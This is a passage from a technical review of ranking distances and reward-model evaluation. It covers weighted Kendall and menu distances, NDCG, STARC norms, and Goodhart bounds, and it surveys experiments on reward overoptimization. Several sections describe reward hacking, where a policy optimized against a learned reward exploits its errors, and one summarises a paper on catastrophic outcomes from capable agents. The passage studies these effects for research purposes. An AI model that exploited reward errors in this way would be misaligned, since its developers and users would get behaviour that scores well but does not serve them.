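- bottom, top, bottom: 3 + 10 + 3 = 16

The distance is 16. Setting it to 23 would violate the triangle inequality, because the steps of the other route add up to less. *Weighted distances between preferences* (Can, 2014) starts from a similar pair of conditions. These allow a class of functions, but the paper shows that only the one that minimizes over routes is a metric that generalizes the Kemeny distance.

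The distance is a metric only if all the weights are positive. If some are zero, it is a pseudometric, which may be what the evaluator wants if nobody looks below the tenth item. The weights don't have to decrease down the list. Farnoud and colleagues point out that readers of a ranking of a hundred cities may care about the best ten and the worst ten, but not the middle. If the weights never increase down the list, you can find the sequence of swaps with the lowest total weight by taking the items in the target's order and moving each one up to its place.

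*Distance Rationalizability of Scoring Rules* (Can, 2015) connects these weights with voting systems that award points for each position on a ballot. If the weight of a swap is the difference in points between the two positions, the option that can be moved to the top of every ballot with the least total weight is the one with the most points. Equal weights give the Borda count. Choosing position weights therefore amounts to deciding how many points each position should get, which people have debated for centuries without agreeing.

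### Counting menus

Nishimura and Ok (2022), in *A Class of Dissimilarity Semimetrics for Preference Relations*, start from the choices a ranking leads to, as Baldiga and Green do. For each menu of two or more items, they count the items that are best under one ordering but not the other. The distance is the total over all menus. With strict orderings, each menu has a single best item, so every menu on which the choices differ adds 2.

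In the example, the target, M1 and M2 make the same choice from five of the 11 menus and differ on these six:

| Menu | Target | M1 | M2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | A | B | A |
| B, C | B | B | C |
| A, B, C | A | B | A |
| A, B, D | A | B | A |
| B, C, D | B | B | C |
| A, B, C, D | A | B | A |

M1 has four differences from the target and M2 has two, so their distances from it are 8 and 4, respectively. Swapping B and C changes nothing when A is available.

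Listing every menu is impossible for a hundred responses, but the distance can be calculated by adding up each item's contribution. An item with b items below it in one ordering, b′ in the other, and c below it in both adds 2ᵇ + 2ᵇ′ − 2 × 2ᶜ. For M1, A adds 8 + 4 − 8 = 4, B adds the same, and C and D add nothing.

The resulting weights halve with each step down the list, because a swap one place lower affects half as many menus. Swapping the 11th and 12th items therefore counts about a thousandth as much as swapping the first two. This follows from treating all menus as equally likely, which makes each item available half the time.

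Aveni and colleagues relax that assumption by giving menus of each size k their own weight βₖ, and each item its own weight μ:

d = Σ over menus of β × (total μ of the items that are best under only one ordering)

This distance is again the smallest total weight of a sequence of swaps that turns one ordering into the other. The weight of swapping neighbors i and j is a factor for their position times (μᵢ + μⱼ). Three axioms characterize the family: the relaxed form of betweenness, a requirement that the ratio between the swap weights at two positions be the same for every pair of items, and a requirement that the contributions of the two items add up. If only menus of two count and all items have the same item weight μ, the result is the Kendall distance, up to scale.

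Position weights that look arbitrary can reflect how likely a swap is to matter. To illustrate their distance, Farnoud and colleagues use weights that fall by 10% with each position, so swapping the top two cities has weight 1 and swapping the fourth and fifth has weight 0.73. The same relative weights arise if every item is independently available 10% of the time. A swap then matters only if both items are available and everything above them isn't. The probability of this falls by 10% with each step down.

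Some weighting schemes can't be justified this way. If no menu has a negative weight, the penalty for a swap can't rise toward the bottom of the list, and it must fall at least as fast near the top as further down. This rules out distances that emphasize both ends of the list, as well as those with a sharp cutoff, such as counting swaps equally in the first few positions and ignoring the rest.

The distance is a metric only if every item and the menus of two items have positive weight, because the order of the two lowest-ranked items affects the choice only when the menu contains just those two. This condition can conflict with the intended use. If a developer always picks the best of 16 responses from a pool of 100, only menus of 16 count, and the order of the 15 lowest-ranked responses never affects the choice. The right measure is then a pseudometric that ignores their order.

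The menu distance penalizes ties more than the Kemeny distance does. For example, the ordering A D C B and a model that gives all four responses the same score are both at Kemeny distance 3 from the target, if a tie counts as half a reversal. Their menu distances are 8 and 17. The second is larger because the constant model leaves every item in every menu as a possible choice. Breaking its ties at random would give an average menu distance of only 12.8, so the measure penalizes ties more than random guesses. That may suit an economist who wants to predict what a person will choose, but it is too severe if a coin flip settles ties anyway.

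Item weights don't capture similarity. If all menus count equally, M2's mistake would be penalized more than M1's only when C's weight was greater than B's plus twice A's, and there is no obvious reason why it should be. Adding up the target reward lost on each menu does make M2 worse, with a total loss of 16 against 4 for M1.

### Three scores that favor the top

Researchers often compare rankings with scores that give extra weight to the top ranks but were not designed as metrics. *Personalized RewardBench* reports three such scores.

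- Weighted tau is Kendall's tau with a weight for each pair of items, equal to 1 divided by the sum of their positions in one of the two rankings.
- Rank-biased overlap takes the share of items that the two top-d lists have in common, for every depth d, and averages these shares with weights that shrink as d grows. Here each weight is 0.8 times the previous one.
- NDCG, or normalized discounted cumulative gain, gives each item points for its place in the target ranking and divides them by a factor that grows with its place in the ranking under test. The total is then divided by the highest possible total. With six items, the points are 63, 31, 15, 7, 3 and 1.

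The table shows how closely the benchmark's ranking of six reward models agrees with their ranking by best-of-n results. It also shows the value each measure would have for a reversed, random or identical ranking.

| Measure | Reported or calculated agreement | Reversed | Random, on average | Identical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NDCG | 0.918 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 1 |
| Rank-biased overlap | 0.573 | 0.18 | 0.35 | 0.74 |
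| Weighted tau | 0.341 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| Spearman's rho | 0.257 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| Kendall's tau | 0.200 | −1 | 0 | 1 |

A random ranking gets an NDCG of about 0.70, so the two competing benchmarks in the paper, which score 0.66 and 0.70, do about as well as chance. On rank-biased overlap, however, 0.70 is close to perfect. Two identical lists score only 0.74 because the formula reserves some weight for depths beyond the sixth item.

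When the scores are rescaled so that chance is 0 and perfect agreement is 1, NDCG is 0.73 and rank-biased overlap is 0.57, which are closer to Spearman's 0.26 but still higher. The remaining gap comes from how the measures weight errors at different ranks. If the models are numbered from best to worst by their best-of-n results, the benchmark ranks them 1, 5, 3, 4, 6, 2. It gets first place right, which alone supplies two thirds of the highest possible NDCG total. It also puts the second-best model last, which lowers NDCG only a little but lowers Spearman's rho a lot.

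A benchmark that picked the right winner and ordered the other five models at random would have an average NDCG of 0.94, higher than the 0.918 reported. The actual Spearman correlation among those five models is −0.3. *Personalized RewardBench* concludes that its accuracy scores are "a faithful predictor" of how a reward model will steer a policy. The evidence for this is thin, since a random ranking of six models puts the right model first one time in six. A developer who only wanted the best of these six for best-of-n would still have chosen correctly using the benchmark.

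Small changes in a ranking also affect the scores differently. Training policies with PPO, a policy gradient method, gave the same order of reward models as best-of-n, except that fourth and fifth place swapped. Weighted tau rose from 0.34 to 0.48, but rank-biased overlap stayed at 0.573. Weighted tau also isn't symmetric, because it depends on which ranking supplies the positions. Using the best-of-n ranking instead of the benchmark's would lower it from 0.34 to 0.28.

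### Who chooses the weights?

Any weighting gives the evaluator a choice, and that choice can decide which model wins.

| Cost of the mistake | M1 | M2 |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 1 | 1 |
| Lost clicks | 0.342 | 0.057 |
| Menus with a different choice | 4 | 2 |
| Product of target rewards | 90 | 9 |
| Gap in target reward | 1 | 8 |

An evaluator who has already seen the results can report whichever row favors the model they prefer and find a published argument for that choice. With many items, there are far more weights to adjust, and some set of weights would probably favor that model in almost any close comparison. Equal weights leave nothing to adjust, which is an advantage for a public leaderboard.

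The usual reply is that equal weights are also a choice. An evaluator who reports the Kendall distance assumes, without having to defend it, that the user only compares pairs and loses the same amount from every wrong pick.

The reply is correct, but it justifies only weights based on something measurable. An evaluator can measure click rates, menu sizes and reward gaps, and use them to choose the weights before looking at any results. A developer with a particular policy in mind can also use the probability that the policy produces each response. A decay rate of 0.8 is much harder to defend if nobody has connected it to what users do.

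Kumar and Vassilvitskii offer some evidence that weighting makes evaluation more robust. On about 80,000 search queries, the correlation between the Kendall distance and the footrule rose from 0.960 to 0.978 when they added position weights, so the choice between the two measures mattered less. But two measures that both give little weight to most of the list will tend to agree, even if the weights emphasize the wrong positions.

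Sometimes the evaluator can show that the exact weights don't matter. M1 chooses differently from the target on one menu of two, two menus of three and the one menu of four. M2 differs on only one menu of two and one menu of three. If all items have equal weight and every wrong choice counts the same, M2 is at least as close to the target as M1, however much weight each menu size gets. The evaluator still has to decide whether a wrong choice that loses 8 points of reward is worse than one that loses 1.

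## What each distance guarantees under optimization

The harm an error does depends on how hard the developer optimizes. In the four-response example, M1 swaps the two best responses (worth 10 and 9) and M2 swaps the middle two (worth 9 and 1). Suppose best-of-n draws n different responses at random from the four. The table shows each model's expected regret, in points of target reward.

| Candidates | M1 | M2 |
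|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.17 | 1.33 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 |

With two candidates, each model chooses wrongly on one of the six possible pairs. M1 loses 1 when choosing between A and B, and M2 loses 8 when choosing between B and C. With three candidates, M2 makes its mistake only if A is missing, and it never does with four because A is always present. M2 is therefore the worse model with two or three candidates and the better one with four. A distance gives each model a single number, so no distance can rank these two models correctly for every number of candidates.

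In practice the draws are independent, so the same response can appear twice. M2 then has the larger regret up to n = 7, and M1 does from n = 8 on.

### From ranking errors to regret

With two candidates, expected regret is the probability of misordering each pair times the pair's gap in target reward, averaged over the pairs. *Pointwise or Pairwise* (2026) uses a sum of this kind to prove a lower bound on the worst-case regret of any reward-learning method.

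The sum is often small, because noisy labels mostly cause mistakes on close pairs. A Bradley-Terry judge with the target's rewards misorders A and B 27% of the time, for an average loss of 0.27. The same judge misorders B and C so rarely that the average loss is 0.003. This average never exceeds 0.28, whatever the gap. *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks* (2025) builds on the same relation between gaps and mistakes, and obtains a tighter bound on regret when the labelers' preferences are clearer.

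That is reassuring when the errors come from label noise and the choice is between two candidates. It doesn't cover a reward model with a systematic error like M2's, or a choice among thousands of candidates.

### One misplaced response

An earlier example put the worst of 100 responses first and ranked the rest correctly. With m responses, the misplaced one forms a discordant pair with each of the others. It moves m − 1 places, and the others move one place each, so the squared moves add up to (m − 1)² + (m − 1) = m(m − 1). The usual formulas then give

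Kendall's τ = 1 − 4/m

Spearman's ρ = 1 − 6/(m + 1)

Suppose a reward model orders 1,000 responses correctly, except that it ranks the worst one first. Kendall's tau is then 0.996, Spearman's rho is 0.994, and pairwise accuracy is 99.8%. But if all 1,000 responses are available, optimizing for the highest score selects the worst one. Tau and rho remain high because tau averages over about half a million pairs and rho over 1,000 responses, so one misplaced response has little effect on either.

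Milder optimization still works well. If the target rewards are evenly spaced from 0 to 1, the average target reward of the chosen response is as follows.

| Candidates | Average target reward |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.67 |
| 16 | 0.93 |
| 31 | 0.94 |
| 100 | 0.89 |
| 500 | 0.50 |
| 1,000 | 0 |

This rise and fall is an example of Goodhart's law, which Strathern worded as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure" (quoted in Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024, *Catastrophic Goodhart*).

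*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski et al., 2024) explains the law geometrically. To illustrate with M1, suppose training starts from a policy that gives all four responses equally often, and always shifts probability in the direction that raises M1's average score fastest. At first, probability moves away from C and D, and the average target reward rises from 5 to about 9.5. Once C and D have no probability left, M1's score can rise further only if probability shifts from A to B, which lowers the average target reward to 9. The paper uses this geometry to derive an early-stopping rule with bounds on regret.

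Requiring a learned reward to avoid all such reversals is too strict. Skalse and colleagues cite an earlier proof that if two reward functions never rank any two policies in opposite ways, either they order all policies identically or one of them assigns every policy the same value.

### STARC in a large environment

STARC distances come with a bound on worst-case regret, so they might seem to avoid this problem. Whether they do depends on the norm.

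Take an environment with one state, in which the agent picks one of m responses. The target rewards are evenly spaced, and the learned reward again moves the worst response to the top. Canonicalization with a random policy then just subtracts the mean from each reward function. With L2 norms, the distance is √(2(1 − c)), where c is the Pearson correlation. Because the rewards are evenly spaced, c is the same as Spearman's ρ, so

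d = √(12/(m + 1))

On a scale from 0 to 2, this is 0.11 for a thousand responses and 0.003 for a million. In both cases, the worst-case loss is the target's entire range.

Soundness means that this loss, as a share of the range, is at most a constant U times the distance. U must therefore be at least √((m + 1)/12), which is 9 for a thousand responses and 289 for a million. Kwa and colleagues put the number of possible token sequences in their setting above 10²⁰⁰⁰, so U would exceed 10⁹⁹⁹.

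The L1 version gives an even smaller distance, about 8/m. L1 predicted regret best among the unweighted norms that Skalse and colleagues tried in STARC, but they tested them only in small environments.

If the distance instead uses the maximum norm, which takes only the largest absolute value, it equals 2, the largest possible, for any m. After normalization, the worst response has a value of −1 under the target and 1 under the learned reward. In a one-state environment, this version is sound with U = 2 for any number of responses. This is because switching policies can change the average difference between the two normalized rewards by at most twice the distance, and the target's normalized range is at least 1.

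These results are consistent with the theorem that all STARC metrics are equivalent up to constants, because the theorem applies to a fixed environment and the constants can depend on the environment's size. In this example, the maximum-norm distance is 18 times the L2 distance with a thousand responses and 577 times with a million.

The maximum norm requires the largest error over all responses, which no ordinary test set can provide. If one response in a million is misplaced, a random sample of 500 responses has a 0.05% chance of containing it.

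### Independent normal errors

The averages work much better when the errors are normal noise. Suppose the target rewards follow a normal distribution, and the learned reward is the target plus independent normal noise. Take two random responses and let g be the gap between their target rewards, in standard deviations. The gap between their learned rewards, also in standard deviations, is

c × g + √(1 − c²) × h

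where c is again the Pearson correlation and h is independent of g with the same distribution. If we plot g and h as a point on a plane, all directions from the origin are equally likely. The two gaps have opposite signs when the point falls in one of two opposite wedges, each with an angle of arccos(c). The chance of a discordant pair is therefore arccos(c)/π, which gives

pairwise accuracy = 1/2 + arcsin(c)/π

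Kendall's τ = (2/π) × arcsin(c)

Spearman's ρ = (6/π) × arcsin(c/2)

| Pearson correlation | Accuracy | Kendall's τ | Spearman's ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 67% | 0.33 | 0.48 |
| 0.71 | 75% | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| 0.90 | 86% | 0.71 | 0.89 |
| 0.99 | 95% | 0.91 | 0.99 |

All three increase with c, so it doesn't matter which of them an evaluator uses to rank reward models.

The same number also determines the result of best-of-n. A response with a learned reward z standard deviations above average has an expected target reward c × z standard deviations above average. For every n, best-of-n with the learned reward therefore achieves a share c of the gain from selecting with the target itself. A reward model with 75% accuracy gets 71% of that gain, and the expected target reward always increases with n.

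Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, also assume independent normal rewards, and ask how much gain a given amount of preference data can support. They measure the amount of optimization by the KL divergence from the starting policy. This is the average, over the new policy's responses, of the logarithm of how many times more likely each response has become. They prove that the gain in target reward is at most

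σ × √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

where σ is the standard deviation of the target reward, K is the KL divergence, M is the number of labeled pairs, and p is the chance that a response is a candidate answer to the current prompt.

The limit on data follows because M pairs contain at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM are candidates. The labels contain no information about the other responses, so the policy can't do better than the best of about 2pM random draws. That maximum grows so slowly that doubling it would require raising the number of candidates to the fourth power, for example from a thousand to a trillion.

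In experiments with a large gold reward model, a formula of this form fit the results closely. The theory still understates how much can be learned, because it assumes that the reward of one response gives no information about the rewards of similar ones.

### Rare, very large errors

Kwa and colleagues model the learned reward as the target plus an independent error, and select the responses whose learned reward exceeds a threshold. They show that the result of this selection depends on whether the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an error above x falls more slowly than any exponential as x grows.

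Suppose the target reward has no upper limit. If the error's tail is light enough, as with normally distributed error, the average target reward of the selected responses grows without limit as the threshold rises. If the error is heavy-tailed, and its tail is sufficiently heavier than the target's, the average falls back to what it was before any selection.

A learned reward can be high because the response is good or because the error is large. If quality and error are both normally distributed, a very high learned reward most likely comes from a fairly good response with a fairly large error, since an extreme value of either is far rarer. If the error has heavy tails, a very high learned reward more likely comes from an ordinary response with one enormous error.

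Rank-based measures are barely affected by rare, large errors. Suppose a reward model scores responses perfectly, except that it gives a huge bonus to a random 0.1% of them. Its pairwise accuracy is still 99.9%. If the highest-scoring of 16 candidates is selected, it has the bonus only 1.6% of the time, but with 1,000 candidates this rises to 63%, and the expected quality of a response with the bonus is only average. The Pearson correlation would be very low on a test set that included such a response, but a test set of 500 responses has a 61% chance of including none.

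Developers often penalize KL divergence to keep a policy from exploiting errors in the learned reward. Kwa and colleagues prove that this may not help when the learned reward is heavy-tailed, because some policies get an arbitrarily high learned reward with almost no divergence. For example, suppose the chance of an error above x is 1/x³ when x is large. A policy can raise the chance of an error above 1,000 from one in a billion to 1%, which adds at least 10 to its average learned reward with a KL divergence of only 0.15. A policy that produces errors above a million once in 100,000 responses gains as much with a divergence of 0.0003. If the learned reward were normal with a standard deviation of 1, a gain of 10 would require a divergence of at least 50.

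Kwa and colleagues examined two open models to find out whether real reward models have heavy tails. The scores of one, Starling 7B-alpha, on 16,000 texts from a Llama chat model looked approximately normal. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high scores, but those they found were so improbable that using one 1% of the time would require a KL divergence of 13 and raise the average score by about 0.02. This suggests light-tailed errors, though the search covered only a tiny part of the possible sequences and both models are small by current standards.

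### Errors that depend on quality

Experiments with language models have found that more optimization can hurt, which should never happen if reward models' errors are light-tailed and independent of quality. Kwa and colleagues think optimization probably hurts because error and quality are dependent.

Kwa and colleagues give an example in which the target reward is normal with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The error has a standard deviation of 2 for responses whose target reward is within 1 of the mean, and is zero for all others. Very high learned rewards come almost entirely from mediocre responses with large positive errors. As the threshold for selecting responses by learned reward rises, the average target reward of the selected responses approaches 1, not 0 as the paper states, because responses with a target reward near 1 need smaller errors to pass the threshold than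 other responses in that range. The paper's point still stands, since the average doesn't grow without limit.

In this example, the reward model that is closer to the target by an average distance is the worse one to optimize hard. If all responses had the same error distribution as the mediocre ones, the Pearson correlation would be 0.45, and best-of-50 would already select responses with an average target reward above 1. Removing the errors on the best and worst responses raises the correlation to 0.52 but caps the target reward that optimization can achieve.

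Commenters on *When is Goodhart catastrophic*, the forum post that grew into the paper, also criticized the independence assumption. One pointed out that a proxy usually fails because it behaves differently in unfamiliar situations. For example, smiling faces normally indicate happy people, but not in a world full of artificial smiling faces. Another objected to calling a return to the starting level "catastrophic", since a policy that exploits such a proxy could do far worse.

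*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) studies the more serious possibility of a catastrophic outcome. In its model, nearly all conceivable outcomes are much worse than the present situation, and an agent that does nothing in particular leaves things roughly as they are. A highly capable agent can reach almost any outcome, so if its reward function contains too little information about the designer's preferences, the outcome it chooses is probably terrible. Limiting the agent's capabilities by the right amount avoids this and still gives valuable results. The theorem assumes that acceptable outcomes are this rare, so how worrying the result is depends on whether the same is true of real environments.

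### The bound in Correlated Proxies

Another approach is to allow any kind of error but limit how far the policy can move from a base policy, such as the language model before it is trained on the reward. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) measure the Pearson correlation c between the learned reward and the target reward on the states and actions that the base policy visits. They call the learned reward a correlated proxy if c is positive. By their definition, reward hacking occurs when a policy optimized for the learned reward earns less target reward than the base policy.

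They measure the policy's movement by the chi-squared divergence, χ². For each state and action, take the number of times more likely the new policy is to visit it than the base policy, and subtract 1. The divergence is the average of this quantity over the new policy's visits. Their theorem is

target gain ≥ (1/c) × (learned gain − √((1 − c²) × χ²))

Both gains are relative to the base policy, and each is in standard deviations of that reward under the base policy.

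The proof splits the standardized learned reward into c times the standardized target plus a remainder. Under the base policy, the remainder has mean zero and variance 1 − c². By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, moving to a new policy can change the remainder's mean by at most √((1 − c²)χ²). Any gain in the learned reward beyond this bound must come from the target.

The bound is nearly exact for the reward model that ranks the worst of 1,000 responses first. If the base policy picks at random, the correlation is 0.994, but a policy that always gives the top-scoring response has a χ² of 999. By the theorem, the target reward can fall by at most 1.74 standard deviations, and it falls by 1.73. A policy that picks at random from the 32 highest-scoring responses has a χ² of only 30. The theorem then guarantees a gain of at least 1.08 standard deviations, and the actual gain is 1.57.

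With normal noise, the bound is very loose. For best-of-n with continuous scores, χ² is (n − 1)²/(2n − 1). The table shows the gains for a correlation of 0.9.

| Candidates | Guaranteed gain | Actual gain |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.35 | 0.51 |
| 8 | 0.71 | 1.28 |
| 16 | 0.66 | 1.59 |
| 100 | −0.61 | 2.26 |

The guarantee must hold for every reward model with this correlation, including those with a few severe errors near the top of the ordering, so it disappears long before the actual gain stops growing.

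To use the bound, a developer needs to know the correlation, which requires target rewards for a sample of the base policy's behavior. The new policy must also avoid anything the base policy never does. In a comment on the forum post, Kwa calls this approach restrictive because the new policy can't make any state exponentially more likely, so the method probably helps only when the base policy is already capable. Laidlaw and colleagues add that for any correlation between 0 and 1, there are environments in which a better policy exists but the bound never rises above zero.

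They also tested chi-squared penalties in five environments. The table shows the median target reward for penalties on the states and actions that the policy visits.

| Environment | Base policy | No penalty | KL penalty | Chi-squared penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.25 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic policy | −12.26 | −29.57 | −11.73 | −11.17 |
| Glucose monitoring (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −48.9 | −47.6 |
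| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 |
| Gridworld | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.86 | 9.17 |

In all five environments, the learned or hand-written reward correlated with the target reward under the base policy, but optimizing it without a penalty led to reward hacking every time. Keeping the optimized policy close to the base policy prevented the hacking. The evidence that a chi-squared penalty works better than a KL penalty is weaker, because several of the differences are small. Laidlaw and colleagues also report each penalty at its best strength, judged by the target reward, which a developer normally can't observe.

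The choice of what to penalize made a bigger difference. Penalizing changes in the policy's actions, as developers do with language models, did not improve on the base policy in the glucose task. Slightly lowering insulin doses barely changes the actions, but over time it can push a patient's glucose far outside the healthy range. For a language model that gives a single response, the two kinds of penalty are equivalent.

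### Bounds from pairwise accuracy

Most evaluators only have preference labels, so a bound that starts from pairwise accuracy would be more useful to them. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) proves such a bound for the win rate, the chance that the chosen response beats a random response from the base policy.

Let ε be the chance that the reward model misorders two random responses from the base policy, with ties counted as in the Kemeny distance. Best-of-n makes each response at most n times as likely as it was under the base policy, so the win rate according to the reward model differs from the true win rate by at most n × ε.

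The full theorem compares best-of-n with any other policy. Up to a constant factor, the difference in win rate is at most n × ε × log(1/ε) plus a term for the part of the other policy's behavior that n draws from the base policy can't reproduce. A larger n shrinks the second term but increases the effect of errors. Sriraman and Block also prove that in the worst case, no other way of sampling and scoring responses does better by more than a logarithmic factor.

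This is the strongest guarantee that a distance that counts pairs can give, but it is weak at realistic accuracies. With 90% accuracy, n × ε reaches 1 at ten candidates, and the bound is then uninformative because a difference between probabilities can't exceed 1. Under normal noise, a model with the same accuracy would achieve 95% of the possible gain at any n. An evaluator can't tell from accuracy alone which of these situations applies.

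Sriraman and Block propose picking at random from a fixed top share of the candidates, instead of taking the highest-scoring one, to keep additional candidates from doing harm. In the example with one misplaced response, picking from the top 32 of 1,000 gives an average target reward of 0.95. Ordinary best-of-n reaches at most 0.94 and then declines as n grows.

A high win rate doesn't guarantee a high reward. Suppose the best of 1,000 responses is worth 100, the second best is worth 1, and the rest are worth less. A reward model that only swaps the top two has one discordant pair out of 499,500. If all the responses are available, choosing the model's top response lowers the win rate only from 99.95% to 99.85%, but it lowers the target reward from 100 to 1. Sriraman and Block prove that, in general, no bound on expected reward follows from pairwise error. They regard the win rate as the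 more natural goal when people only ever compare responses. That is fair if nobody can say how much better one response is than another, but it doesn't justify ignoring the size of a loss that the evaluator can measure.

### Checking the finalists

Judging whether one choice is good takes much less information than computing a distance over all responses. *World Models Need Not Be Right to Rank Policies Right* (2026) considers a developer who uses a learned simulator to pick the best of several policies, but its proof applies to any estimated score. If the model scores the chosen candidate at least as high as the truly best one, the true gap between them can't exceed the model's error in estimating that gap. Errors that raise or lower both scores equally cancel out, and errors on other candidates don't affect the bound.

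For example, M2 picks C when the candidates are B, C and D. It scores C 8 points above B, but the target puts B 8 points above C, so M2's error in the gap is 16. The regret of 8 is within that bound.

The evaluator doesn't know which candidate is best, so they must check the chosen one against each serious rival. The paper's method compares only the finalists, using real outcomes that the developer kept out of training. This check wouldn't show whether the reward model is safe to use in further training, but it could catch a terrible response that a ranking with 99.8% accuracy had put first.

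## Experiments with language models: agreement scores and trained policies

Bounds describe the worst case. Since 2024, several teams have run experiments to test whether an agreement score predicts results with the reward models that developers actually train. Most take several reward models, measure how well each agrees with a target, optimize a policy against each one, and check whether the reward models that agreed better also produced better policies.

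The result is a correlation across reward models, with published values ranging from below zero to 0.96. Much of that spread comes from the choice of reward models, and a single unusual one can change the conclusion.

### Measuring overoptimization

Most of these experiments use a gold reward model as the target. Gao, Schulman and Hilton introduced the setup in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), where they trained other reward models on the gold model's preferences. According to *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), the gold model is usually much larger than the others, to imitate human preferences that are too complex for a real reward model to capture.

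When a developer optimizes a policy against one of the smaller models, that model's score nearly always goes up. The gold score rises at first and then often falls, which researchers call overoptimization. Gao, Schulman and Hilton found that overoptimization was a persistent problem, although larger reward models and more training data reduced it.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) describes one way to measure overoptimization, which is to plot the smaller model's score and the gold score as optimization continues and measure the gap between them. A widening gap doesn't always mean that the policy is getting worse. If the errors are independent normal noise, the smaller model's score rises faster than the gold score, but both keep rising. It is safer to look for the point where the gold score starts to fall.

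### Ten reward models with flipped labels

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, tested which agreement score best predicts the result of optimization. They trained ten reward models on the same set of about 105,000 preference pairs, reversing a different share of the labels for each. Each model served as the gold reward model for the other nine, giving 90 combinations. Wen and colleagues optimized a small Llama 3 model with best-of-1,280 and with PPO, and expressed each result as a share of the improvement from optimizing directly for the gold reward.

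The agreement scores are based on five responses to each prompt, with prompts from RewardBench, the predecessor of RewardBench 2. The table shows the Spearman correlation between each agreement score and the results of optimization. The number after ± is the spread over 64 fresh draws of responses.

| Agreement score | Best-of-n | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Chatterjee's xi | 0.677 ± 0.026 | 0.688 ± 0.026 |
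| Kendall's tau | 0.665 ± 0.016 | 0.686 ± 0.019 |
| Spearman's rho | 0.664 ± 0.015 | 0.680 ± 0.019 |
| Pearson correlation | 0.663 ± 0.012 | 0.685 ± 0.016 |
| Accuracy, all ten pairs | 0.656 ± 0.015 | 0.671 ± 0.018 |
| NDCG | 0.655 ± 0.032 | 0.658 ± 0.039 |
| Accuracy, two responses per prompt | 0.635 ± 0.039 | 0.642 ± 0.047 |
| Calibration error | 0.173 ± 0.016 | 0.063 ± 0.014 |

The first four scores are effectively tied. Accuracy over all ten pairs is a rescaling of Kendall's tau, so apart from rare ties the two should predict equally well, yet their correlations differ by 0.009 and 0.015. Those differences indicate how precise the table is, and the gaps between Kendall, Spearman and Pearson are smaller.

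The spread also leaves out a larger source of uncertainty, because Wen and colleagues redrew the responses but kept the same ten reward models and trained policies. In their main experiment, accuracy on RewardBench's original pairs had a Spearman correlation of 0.610 with the PPO results. A later experiment with the same reward models, also without a KL penalty, gave 0.484. That difference is far larger than any gap among the top four scores.

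Chatterjee's xi scored highest, but it would be a risky choice elsewhere because it can't distinguish a perfect ranking from a completely reversed one. To calculate it, an evaluator lists the responses in the target's order and adds up the absolute differences between the reward model's ranks for neighboring responses. A smaller total gives a higher xi. If the reward model ranks five responses perfectly, the ranks are 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and the total is 4. If it reverses the order, the ranks are 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 and the total is also 4. Xi presumably did well here because none of the ten models ranked responses that badly.

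Calibration error measures how closely a reward model's confidence matches its accuracy. The evaluator groups pairs by score gap and, in each group, compares the share that the model ranks correctly with the share that the Bradley-Terry formula predicts. Calibration error is of little use for predicting best-of-n results, because multiplying every score by ten changes the calibration but not which response scores highest.

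The near tie among the correlations may result from how the experiment created errors. Random label flips probably act much like independent noise, and under independent normal noise all the correlations rise together, so any of them works. Systematic errors, such as always overrating long answers, would be a harder test.

Wen and colleagues found clear exceptions under best-of-n to another implication of independent normal noise, that accuracy determines the degree of overoptimization. The gold score hardly fell as the number of candidates grew when the gold model was the one trained on unflipped labels, but with the model trained on 15% flipped labels as gold, it fell noticeably for nearly all the other reward models, even where their accuracy was similar.

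### Which responses to compare

The choice of responses mattered more than the choice of formula. RewardBench's original pairs come from a variety of models, with one pair per prompt. Accuracy on these pairs correlated at 0.753 with the best-of-n results, higher than for any measure in the table, but at only 0.610 with the PPO results, lower than for every measure in the table except calibration error.

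Wen and colleagues found no consistent benefit from testing a reward model on responses from the policy that it will be used to optimize. For best-of-n, the policy's own responses gave a correlation of 0.644, while responses from a different model, Vicuna-7B, gave 0.703. For PPO, the policy's own responses gave the highest correlation of the four sources, 0.648, but the lead over the next source was within the spread.

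The quality of the responses mattered more. The most informative pairs contained a middling response and a poor one for best-of-n, but a good response and a middling one for PPO. Wen and colleagues explain that PPO moves the policy further, so the reward model has to compare more good responses. A test set full of obviously bad answers is therefore a poor guide to how well a reward model will work with PPO.

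The prompts should also match the intended use. Accuracy on math prompts correlated at 0.61 with best-of-n results on math, while accuracy on the other four categories correlated at only 0.24 to 0.34. Under PPO, even math accuracy correlated at 0.15 with math results, perhaps because training on one kind of prompt affects performance on others.

Using five responses per prompt instead of two raised the correlation for accuracy by 0.02 to 0.03, but the comparison is unfair because the two-response set contains fewer responses in total. With the total number of responses fixed, more responses per prompt were still generally better, though the advantage shrank as the test set grew. The advantage may come partly from the number of pairs available, since five responses to one prompt form ten pairs, twice as many as ten responses split evenly across five prompts.

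But labeling is often the main cost, so Wen and colleagues also held the number of comparisons constant and simulated labelers whose mistakes follow a Bradley-Terry model. More responses per prompt still helped to predict best-of-n results, but when there were few comparisons, the benefit faded quickly as the number of responses grew. There was no significant benefit for PPO.

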